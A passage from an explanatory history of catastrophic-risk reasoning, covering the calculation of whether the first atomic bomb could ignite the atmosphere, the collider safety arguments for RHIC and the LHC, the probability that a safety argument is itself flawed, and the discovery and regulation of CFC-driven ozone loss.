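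A safety factor of 1.6 would be worryingly small if a bomb could produce those conditions, but the hot region would also have to be large. A helium nucleus from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before it stops, so a smaller fireball would lose much of its energy through its surface. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air's nuclei, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expected at most 1% to do so. The bomb in the first test fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million. In such a large fireball, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the escaping radiation, which would raise the safety factor further.

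The summary at the front of LA-602 calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but the report ends more cautiously. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

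Bethe (1946) had published a separate argument a few months earlier. A bomb has to heat its own casing and firing mechanism, so the air or water around it reaches only about a million degrees. The centres of ordinary stars reach about 20 million degrees and contain the same elements. If those elements could react explosively at such temperatures, the stars would already have used them up. Stars keep burning only because radiation takes so long to escape from them, whereas a small hot region on Earth loses its energy almost at once.

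Bethe's comparison with stars is sounder than Frisch's argument from undisturbed uranium ore, because the centre of a star is hotter than the air around a bomb and stays hot longer. Bethe still treated the comparison only as support for the calculation, because physicists' knowledge of temperatures inside stars was partly theoretical.

### "Three in a million"

Many accounts of this episode include a probability of three in a million, which comes from a 1959 Sunday newspaper supplement in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than about three in a million, and calculation put the chance "slightly" lower. Three in a million was therefore the limit Compton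 supposedly set, and Buck gave no exact figure for the risk itself. The number has since changed in the retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million in an addendum to his interview.

There is little reason to think that anyone calculated such a probability. LA-602 compares two rates of energy, and a ratio of 1.6 or 1,000 cannot be converted into a chance of disaster without further assumptions. Bethe said Compton had seen neither his calculations nor Konopinski's. In Nautilus, Philip Ball also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's remarks in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

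In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Soon after the war, Time reported, he had told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". The two statements are consistent if "impossible" describes what follows from the physics and "unlikely" allows for the physics being wrong. Teller also allowed for such error in a letter to Enrico Fermi in October 1945. He thought the risk of ignition had been greater at the first test than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because physicists had extrapolated further from known facts for the first test. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make this comparison.

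### Measurements and bigger bombs

The calculation for the first bomb did not automatically apply to later ones, and Bethe wrote in 1946 that any improved bomb would need its own check before a test. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the worry persisted as the United States moved to underwater explosions and then to hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times as powerful as the first bomb. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other and how often oxygen nuclei do. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who did the work, later recalled that nobody had told them directly why the data mattered.

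They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, even very large bombs heat the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature nitrogen nuclei rarely overcome their repulsion. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, without igniting the atmosphere. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated that burning an ocean would require about twenty times as much deuterium as the water contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

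Wiescher and Langanke also point to a reaction that LA-602 left out. Neutrons from the explosions turned some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled its concentration in the atmosphere. The omission shows that an expert list of reactions can be incomplete, although this reaction had no bearing on whether the air would burn.

### Castle Bravo

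An omission had more serious consequences on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it splits into helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which then fuses with deuterium. The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, but the fast neutrons in the explosion broke it up as well, releasing tritium and another neutron each time. The additional tritium caused more fusion, which supplied more neutrons to split the uranium in the bomb. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) loosely attributes the surprise to the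 "decay" of lithium-7, which is in fact stable until a neutron hits it.

Ord and his colleagues, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, cite Castle Bravo as a case where experts in a mature science got a calculation wrong even though they knew lives depended on it. An error of that size would have more than cancelled a safety factor of 1.6. However, the designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the yield accurately, so an omission could easily make the true figure higher than their estimate. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to overstate the danger, and real bombs came nowhere near the temperature at which their margin was thin. Deliberately overstating a danger can make up for many mistakes, but it protects less well against a reaction that nobody has thought to include.

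### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999, shortly before the collider was due to start, *Scientific American* printed a comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek that compared one hypothetical product of the collisions to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. Public alarm followed, and Wilczek wrote a safety review with Jaffe, Busza and one other colleague. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examined three possible catastrophes.

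One feared outcome was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The reviewers calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force, so there was no realistic prospect of making one.

Another was vacuum decay. Physicists regard empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or solid. If our vacuum is not in the most stable state, a violent enough disturbance might change a small region to a more stable state. That change would then spread through the universe at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

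The third possibility, which the reviewers considered in most detail, was a strangelet. Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Some theorists have proposed that matter with a large share of strange quarks, a heavier type, might be more stable, and a strangelet would be a small lump of it. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and stay harmlessly wherever it came to rest, but a negatively charged one would attract nuclei and might absorb them. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that a negatively charged strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might then consume the planet and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.

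This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, and if collisions produced small lumps of it that were negatively charged and lasted long enough to grow. Jaffe and colleagues thought all of this unlikely. They knew of no plausible reason for strangelets to be negative, and thought it even less likely that RHIC would make them, since its collisions are so hot that a fragile lump of matter would have trouble surviving. But in a magazine comment quoted in the law article *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Wilczek himself had called it a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that colliders might produce strangelets of some kind.

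### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

Physicists had evidence besides theory, because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast-moving nuclei from space, constantly hit the Moon, the stars and one another, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions were dangerous, one of them should already have caused a disaster.

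In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument for vacuum decay. They calculated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in its lifetime, so its chance of causing vacuum decay should be no more than about

(2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The Moon has endured about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, but this record is informative about RHIC only if the collisions there are similar, and for strangelets they might not be. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the Moon, the debris continues at close to the speed of light, and any strangelet in it would probably break apart in its next collision. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so their products might be almost at rest, and a slow strangelet would be more likely to survive. If only slow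 strangelets are dangerous, the Moon's survival is very weak evidence that RHIC is safe.

Dar and colleagues found a closer match in the rare head-on collisions in space between two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy. Any strangelet from such a collision would be slow, so it would come to rest in the thin gas between the stars and end up inside a new star when the gas collapsed. It would then turn the star into strange matter, causing a supernova-like explosion that astronomers could see from Earth.

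They used p for the chance that a single RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. From the known numbers of cosmic rays, they calculated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars and is about 10¹⁰ years old, so strangelets would be destroying stars at a rate of

(2.5 × 10¹⁰) × (10¹⁶ × p) / 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p per year

A galaxy has at most about five supernovae in a thousand years. Dar and his co-authors reasoned that astronomers would have noticed a completely new type of supernova if it occurred half as often, or 2.5 × 10⁻³ times per year. So p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, this puts the risk from RHIC below two in a billion per year. They concluded that the machine could safely run for 500 million years.

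The three physicists derived the upper limit of two in a billion from pessimistic assumptions and did not claim that the risk was that high. But with six billion people alive at the time, a risk at the limit would equal an average of 12 deaths a year, so the limit alone was less comforting than "500 million years" suggests.

### Mistakes in the safety arguments

The supernova argument also has a gap. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that a strangelet might be unstable but last longer than about a ten-millionth of a second. In space it would decay long before it reached a star, but at RHIC it might survive long enough to start absorbing nuclei. In that case the absence of extra supernovae would put no upper limit on the risk. They replied that no evidence can rule out a disaster if people may assume whatever physics they like, and they relied mainly on theoretical reasons to think such strangelets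 do not exist.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined possible flaws in the limits that both groups had drawn from cosmic rays. He agreed that these flaws did not affect the theoretical case. But he noticed that the Brookhaven reviewers had changed their position considerably in a later version of their review, conceding that the limits could fail and no longer trying to say what level of risk was acceptable. In another paper, in 2004, he pointed out that different versions of the safety papers misstated the probabilities. Ord and colleagues comment that even if these were only typesetting errors, they show that published estimates of a catastrophic risk can be wrong.

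In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a more basic problem, which affects any argument that a danger must be small because we have survived it. If vacuum decay were common and had destroyed most regions of the universe, anyone still alive would live in a region that had escaped. They would look back on billions of years without vacuum decay, as would people in a universe where it never happens. Under both hypotheses, an observer is certain to find their own planet intact, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1.

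This survivorship effect undermines the figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for vacuum decay, because nobody could survive a vacuum decay to observe it. It weakens the supernova argument much less, since people on Earth could safely watch a distant star explode. The Moon is harder to classify, because if it turned into strange matter it might release enough energy to kill any observers nearby.

Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect by using the age of the Earth. If something regularly destroyed planets or whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprising if such disasters were frequent. Combining this with the Brookhaven figures, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. That limit is far higher than 2 × 10⁻³⁶ but better founded,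 though it depends on a model of when planets formed. The risk remained tiny after the correction, but RHIC had by then been running for five years on a safety argument that did not account for the effect.

### Black holes and several lines of defence

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, revived the concern about black holes because some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that its collisions might produce microscopic ones. Most physicists expected these to evaporate immediately by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. Some physicists had suggested using an accelerator to test Hawking's theory, and critics asked how a safety argument could depend on a theory that still needed testing.

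In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that several different theories all imply that any black holes made in a collider would decay quickly. They then considered what would happen if this was wrong. A stable black hole made by a cosmic ray would normally carry an electric charge, which would slow it down until it stopped inside the Earth. The Earth's survival would therefore be evidence that such black holes are safe. This evidence would fail only if black holes could lose their charge quickly, and physicists know of no reason why a black hole that cannot evaporate would be able to do that.

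Finally, they supposed that black holes were both stable and neutral, and calculated how fast one would grow. Under some assumptions, it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last. If it grew fast enough to be dangerous, cosmic rays would also have made black holes that quickly destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Astronomers see white dwarfs that have lasted far longer than this would allow.

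Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers the possibility that the previous one fails. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, and the real arguments share some physics, so a single mistaken idea might weaken more than one of them.

### The probability that the argument is wrong

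Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg set out in general terms what these episodes have in common. They call the catastrophe X and use A for the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is not, so the total probability of X is the sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

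P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report can supply only that number. The other part of the sum represents argument failure, the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind the estimate is wrong.

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

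P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The following results keep the two 1-in-1,000 figures the same and change only the reported figure.

| Risk stated in the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
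| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| zero | 1 in a million |

The chance that an argument is wrong hardly matters when the stated risk is high, but it sets a floor under very low estimates. In this example, once a report's estimate reaches one in a million, lowering it further makes almost no difference to the overall risk. Checking the argument or finding an independent one would be more useful. The last row of the table also applies to Bethe's "simply impossible", which describes the risk if the physics in his argument was right. For nitrogen in air, though, the floor would be much lower than in the table.

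Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation to judge how often arguments fail. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps to keep it warm. Castle Bravo's designers had an adequate theory but an incomplete model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

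They also looked for error rates in other fields. A study of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. The supernova argument for RHIC takes about 30 steps, so if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. Hospital doses and biomedical papers may be a poor guide to a physics calculation that many experts have examined, and many errors would not change the conclusion. Still, it would be hard to defend the claim that a 30-step argument has less than a one in a billion chance of being wrong.

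### Objections to the formula

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so the disagreement is about how to use it. Allowing for error in an argument raises the estimate when the stated risk is tiny. If the stated risk is one in a billion, the true figure can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. When the stated risk is moderate, it is fair to object that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the danger.

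Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and the stakes would be just as high. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way in which a pencil could do this, so dropping it is no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. With strangelets they don't obviously cancel, because physicists had described how running a collider might cause the disaster, and nobody had described how leaving it off might do so. The reply works for pencils, but people must still judge whether a proposed mechanism is plausible enough to count, which is often what they disagree about.

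The most serious difficulty is that P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea of its value for the LHC. They suppose that society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of catastrophe would then have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) could be no higher than 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume a value that low without a reason.

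Jaffe and colleagues had already given one possible reason, which is that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray limits, if valid, would not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. Finding a mistake in a proof of safety returns us to what we would have believed without the proof. For strangelets, that depends on how likely it is that strange matter is stable, lasts in small lumps, has a negative charge and emerges from a collision between gold nuclei. Someone who finds that combination extremely improbable can reasonably choose a value far below 1 in 1,000, as long as they remember that the theory behind their judgement may also be wrong. The formula therefore shows that one in a billion was too confident as a final answer, but it does not establish that one in a million was right.

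The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues accept this and suppose, pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that their approach is wrong and the report's figure should stand. In the earlier example the estimate would then be

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in 10 million. That is a tenth of their own figure but still 100 times the report's.

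### What safe operation has shown

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the LHC started up in 2008. Neither has harmed the Earth, which is strong evidence that disaster was not likely. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of getting through twenty years would have been only 12%. But the chance of twenty safe years is 99.998% if the risk is one in a million a year, and only negligibly higher if it is one in a trillion. Physicists disagreed about risks of roughly this size, which are too small to distinguish using the colliders' safety record.

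The absence of harm so far may also be weak evidence that no collider has already made a dangerous strangelet. According to the law article *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a strangelet's feared growth inside the Earth would go unnoticed for many years before it overtook the planet. The survivorship problem applies to the colliders' own safety record, because nobody would be left to record a collider destroying the world.

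The particles that detectors record are better evidence than the absence of disaster. A harmless, positively charged strangelet would show that strange matter can exist in small lumps, and a microscopic black hole that evaporated would show that colliders can make black holes. Either would be a precursor, though the evaporation would be reassuring. Physicists have reported neither. This favours the sceptics only modestly, because most theories predicted that the detectors would find neither.

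## CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases, had an excellent safety record. That year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, calculated that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody reported such a loss until 1985. CFCs were responsible, but the loss was over Antarctica, where no model had predicted it, and it was many times greater than expected.

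### A gas that harmed nobody

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, which are poisonous, and leaks killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley of General Motors and his colleagues found that certain compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine (CFCs) would cool a refrigerator just as well. At a chemists' meeting in 1930 he breathed in one of these gases and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable. Manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, foams and spray cans.

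CFCs were safe to handle because their molecules react with hardly anything. Early tests correctly showed that the gas was safe for people near it, but they did not cover what happened to it after it leaked.

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock sailed to Antarctica and found CFCs in the air all the way, using a detector he had invented for traces of gases like these. He and two co-authors reported this in *Nature* in 1973, wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard", and suggested using them to trace the movement of air and sea water. The remark was correct about poisoning, the kind of hazard people then associated with chemicals, because the concentration was less than one part in a billion.

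The amount of CFCs measured in the air roughly matched all that industry had ever produced, so almost nothing was removing them.

### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Molina and Rowland wanted to learn where CFCs would end up, so they first looked for a process that might destroy them in the lower atmosphere. They found none of any importance. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. Hydroxyl (OH), a reactive molecule that breaks down many pollutants, does not react with them. Sunlight near the ground cannot split them either, because CFCs are transparent to wavelengths longer than about 290 nanometres. *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) shows in a diagram that the ozone layer blocks nearly all shorter wavelengths.

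The gases therefore drift upwards for decades until they reach the stratosphere. At 20 to 40 kilometres there is enough short-wave ultraviolet light to break a chlorine atom off the molecule. The chlorine then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The second step also releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with another ozone molecule. According to a lecture slide from Columbia University, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules.

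Without this recycling, CFCs would have been harmless to ozone because they were so scarce. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* gives the abundance of ozone as one part in four million, and in 1974 CFCs were more than a thousand times scarcer than that.

The cycle does not run without interruption. A chlorine atom may meet methane and form hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not attack ozone. Hydroxyl can later free it:

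OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

Ozone loss therefore depends on what share of the chlorine is active at any moment rather than held in inactive compounds, which chemists call reservoirs. That share depends strongly on the amount of hydroxyl in the stratosphere, which chemists knew only roughly in 1974.

Molina and Rowland also calculated how long the process would take. They estimated that a CFC molecule survives for 40 to 150 years on average. If emissions stay constant, the quantity in the air rises until yearly losses equal yearly emissions, at which point

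quantity in the air = yearly emissions × average lifetime

In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFC production. Most of the effect was still to come, even if annual production stayed the same. With an atmospheric lifetime of 50 years, CFCs would eventually build up to fifty years' worth, or ten times the 1974 amount. With a lifetime of 150 years, they would build up to thirty times the 1974 amount.

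Recovery after emissions stopped would be just as slow. If a gas has an average lifetime of 100 years, half of it is still in the air 69 years after the last emission. Anyone who waited to see serious damage would have to live with it for generations, which is an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma.

### Which links could be tested

Unlike Szilard in 1933, Molina and Rowland could name the substance, the reactions and the altitude, so other scientists could check much of the causal chain immediately. Chemists could measure the speed of each reaction in the laboratory. In 1975, balloon measurements in the stratosphere showed that the concentration of CFCs fell with height much as it should if ultraviolet light was destroying them.

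In 1976 James Anderson lowered an instrument through the stratosphere by parachute and detected chlorine monoxide (ClO), the molecule that forms when chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone. The theory that CFCs destroy ozone required ClO to be present, but finding it did not prove that the chlorine came from CFCs, because some natural chlorine also reaches the stratosphere.

Nobody could test the last link, the size of the eventual loss. According to Resources, the National Academy of Sciences expected ozone to fall by only about 0.1% a year at first. That would be about 1% over ten years, far less than the seasonal change in ozone over any one place. The lack of a clear decline by the early 1980s was therefore about as likely if the sceptics were wrong as if they were right, although people often cited it as evidence for them.

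### The Academy's changing estimates

The National Academy of Sciences advises the American government through the National Research Council. It published two reports on the same day in September 1976, one on the chemistry and the other on the wider effects and possible controls (*The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences*, 1977). Three more assessments followed by 1984. Each gave an estimate of the long-term ozone loss if emissions continued at about their current rate.

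| Report | Eventual loss of ozone | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7%, range 2–20% | First full assessment |
| 1979 | 16.5% | A reaction that produces hydroxyl proved much faster than chemists had thought |
| 1982 | 5–9% | Reactions that remove hydroxyl proved faster too |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Further revisions of reaction rates |

The range for 1976 comes from Resources. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reports the 1979 figure, gives the earlier best estimate as 7.5%, and says the 1979 panel expected half of the loss within thirty years.

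Most of the changes in the predicted ozone loss came from changes in the amount of hydroxyl in the model. More hydroxyl frees more chlorine from hydrogen chloride, where it is inactive, and so raises the predicted loss. Early in 1976, Rowland and Molina had also unexpectedly found that chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), a compound missing from their own calculations, lasted long enough to store chlorine in an inactive form. This finding temporarily lowered the estimates and delayed the Academy's reports.

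These revisions show that a mechanism can be right while the estimates based on it are unreliable. Every revision kept the catalytic cycle, but the estimate more than doubled in three years and then fell by three quarters or more in the next five. The range published in 1976 was wide enough to include every later estimate, so it was more useful to readers than any single figure.

### What industry wanted, and the aerosol ban

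DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in a June 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Producers asked governments for time to do research before imposing any restrictions. By 1979 DuPont was arguing that nobody had detected any loss of ozone and that every figure for it was a computer projection based on uncertain assumptions. A British government report of the time was nearly as skeptical. According to Jacobs, it said that understanding of ozone depletion was limited and that such estimates were of doubtful significance.

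In 1975 it was defensible to ask for two or three years of laboratory and balloon work on the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. The theory was a year old, and it relied on a model of the atmosphere that included height but not latitude or seasons. Several of the reaction rates were guesses. Scientists soon found that the calculations had left out a compound, chlorine nitrate, that could change the answer. Laboratory and balloon work was also evidence that scientists could supply.

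Other parts of the sceptics' case were weaker. Some pointed out that volcanoes and sea salt put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs did, but most of that chlorine dissolves in water and rains out before it reaches the stratosphere. Producers also tended to treat uncertainty as a reason to expect less harm, though a reaction missing from the models could just as well increase the loss. And anyone who required a measured fall in ozone as proof would get it only after the gases responsible were in the air and could not be removed.

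In 1976, the Academy's committee thought that some regulation would almost certainly become necessary but that the government could wait up to two years for better data. At 0.1% a year, a two-year delay would destroy roughly 0.2% of the ozone layer. In this case, people could estimate the harm from waiting, and for a short delay it was small.

In March 1978 American regulators published rules that banned nearly all use of CFCs as spray-can propellants from that October, with exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. They acted before anyone had observed any harm. The ban cost manufacturers little, since they could use hydrocarbons or hand pumps instead, and many customers had already stopped buying the cans. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and foam, so regulators did not restrict those uses. They kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was back near its 1974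 level.

### The sceptics' best year

The case against further action on CFCs was strongest in 1984. Better measurements had lowered the Academy's estimate of ozone loss from 16.5% to between 2% and 4%, and estimates usually fall this way when an alarm is false. By a common rule of thumb, each 1% of ozone lost lets through about 2% more of the ultraviolet light that burns skin, so the predicted loss meant an increase of 4% to 8% over a century. Many people accept a larger increase when they move closer to the equator.

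A careful reader could still have found two reasons for caution. The estimates assumed constant emissions, but production was rising again. Calculations published the same year also suggested that if emissions grew by 3% a year, ozone loss could exceed 15% by the middle of the 21st century, because chlorine would overwhelm the nitrogen compounds that help keep it inactive.

The other reason concerned argument failure. The Academy's projections were all based on reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland had written in their first paper that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere, and ten years later the models still left such reactions out. The estimates fell because the rates for reactions already in the models became more accurate, which didn't show that the models included every reaction they needed. The designers of Castle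 Bravo had similarly left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

### The loss over Antarctica

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their finding in *Nature* in May 1985. Observers at the Halley research station had measured the ozone overhead since the 1950s with an instrument on the ground. The average for October, which is spring in Antarctica, fell from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. One hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. A third of the ozone was disappearing each spring, while the Academy expected a loss of a few per cent in a century.

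Satellites had also recorded the loss. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) lists each year's lowest reading, which fell from 194 units in 1979 to 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. Before 1979 scientists had never seen a value below 220. But the processing software flagged readings under 180 as possible errors, and NASA's scientists were still deciding whether to believe them when the British paper appeared. As with fission in the 1930s, the precursor was in the data before anyone recognised it, although this time scientists were looking for one.

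Farman and his colleagues blamed CFCs for the ozone loss, but the reactions they proposed were wrong. Other scientists suggested that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that solar activity had created nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. Rising air would have carried up gases that are common near the ground, and the solar theory required high levels of nitrogen oxides. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 found little of either but very high levels of chlorine monoxide. On a research flight in September 1987, chlorine monoxide rose sharply wherever ozone fell.

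The explanation that survived depends on cold. In the Antarctic winter a belt of wind called the polar vortex isolates the air over the continent, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. The two reservoirs that keep chlorine harmless elsewhere react with each other on the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms, which attack ozone. The cycle described in 1974 would run slowly here because its second step needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce at this height. Instead, two chlorine monoxide molecules join, and sunlight breaks up the pair, freeing both chlorine atoms again. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud particles, so the air has little reactive nitrogen left to bind the chlorine.

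Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would carry chlorine to the stratosphere and that chlorine would destroy ozone in a repeating cycle. They expected a slow, worldwide loss, with most of the chlorine released at 25 to 35 kilometres. The first large loss came at lower altitudes over Antarctica, within a few weeks each spring. Someone checking their specific forecast in 1980 would have found that it had not come true, or not yet, although the most serious damage was already beginning.

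Scientists had time to identify the danger partly because of luck. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone about 50 times as efficiently as chlorine. If industry had found bromine compounds more useful than CFCs in the 1930s, large ozone losses might have begun before anyone had the instruments to detect them or the chemistry to explain them.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the research flights over Antarctica were still under way. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years. The negotiators deliberately based these cuts on the older forecasts of gradual global ozone loss, because scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole.

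A 50% cut would not have been enough, because the gases last so long that they would have kept accumulating. But the Protocol provided for regular scientific reviews, and governments used them to tighten it, agreeing in 1990 to a full phase-out and in 1992 to an earlier date. It worked largely because its members could correct it, as Collingridge would have advised.

In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs, days after a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported a measured decline in ozone over the northern hemisphere. DuPont had asked for that sort of evidence thirteen years earlier. Earlier in March, its chairman had told senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts.

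### Modelling the harm that did not happen

Nobody can check the Academy's forecasts against events, because governments acted. Judging a harm that people prevented requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Worldwide ozone loss has been a few per cent, and that figure alone might make the 1974 warning seem exaggerated.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) used a computer model of the atmosphere that included the reactions on cloud particles to simulate uncontrolled emissions of ozone-depleting gases growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world's ozone falls 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then nearly disappears by 2058 because the air there has become cold enough for the reactions now seen over Antarctica. By 2060,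 the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubles in northern mid-latitude summers.

The tropical ozone layer hardly changes for decades before it collapses. In 2050, a person in that world could have cited the tropical record as evidence that the danger was limited to other places.

A blog post, *It's official*, notes that the model leaves out the warming of the sea surface by CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and the chemical effects of the extra ultraviolet light lower in the atmosphere. A larger uncertainty is how people would have behaved. Growth of 3% a year doubles emissions about every 23 years, and it is hard to believe that governments would have allowed this until 2065 while the ozone disappeared. The simulation is good evidence of how dangerous unlimited use of CFCs would have been, but weaker evidence of how much the Protocol achieved, because without the treaty governments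 would probably still have acted, though later and after more damage. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, who had worked out the chlorine cycle independently in the 1970s, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

### Recovery

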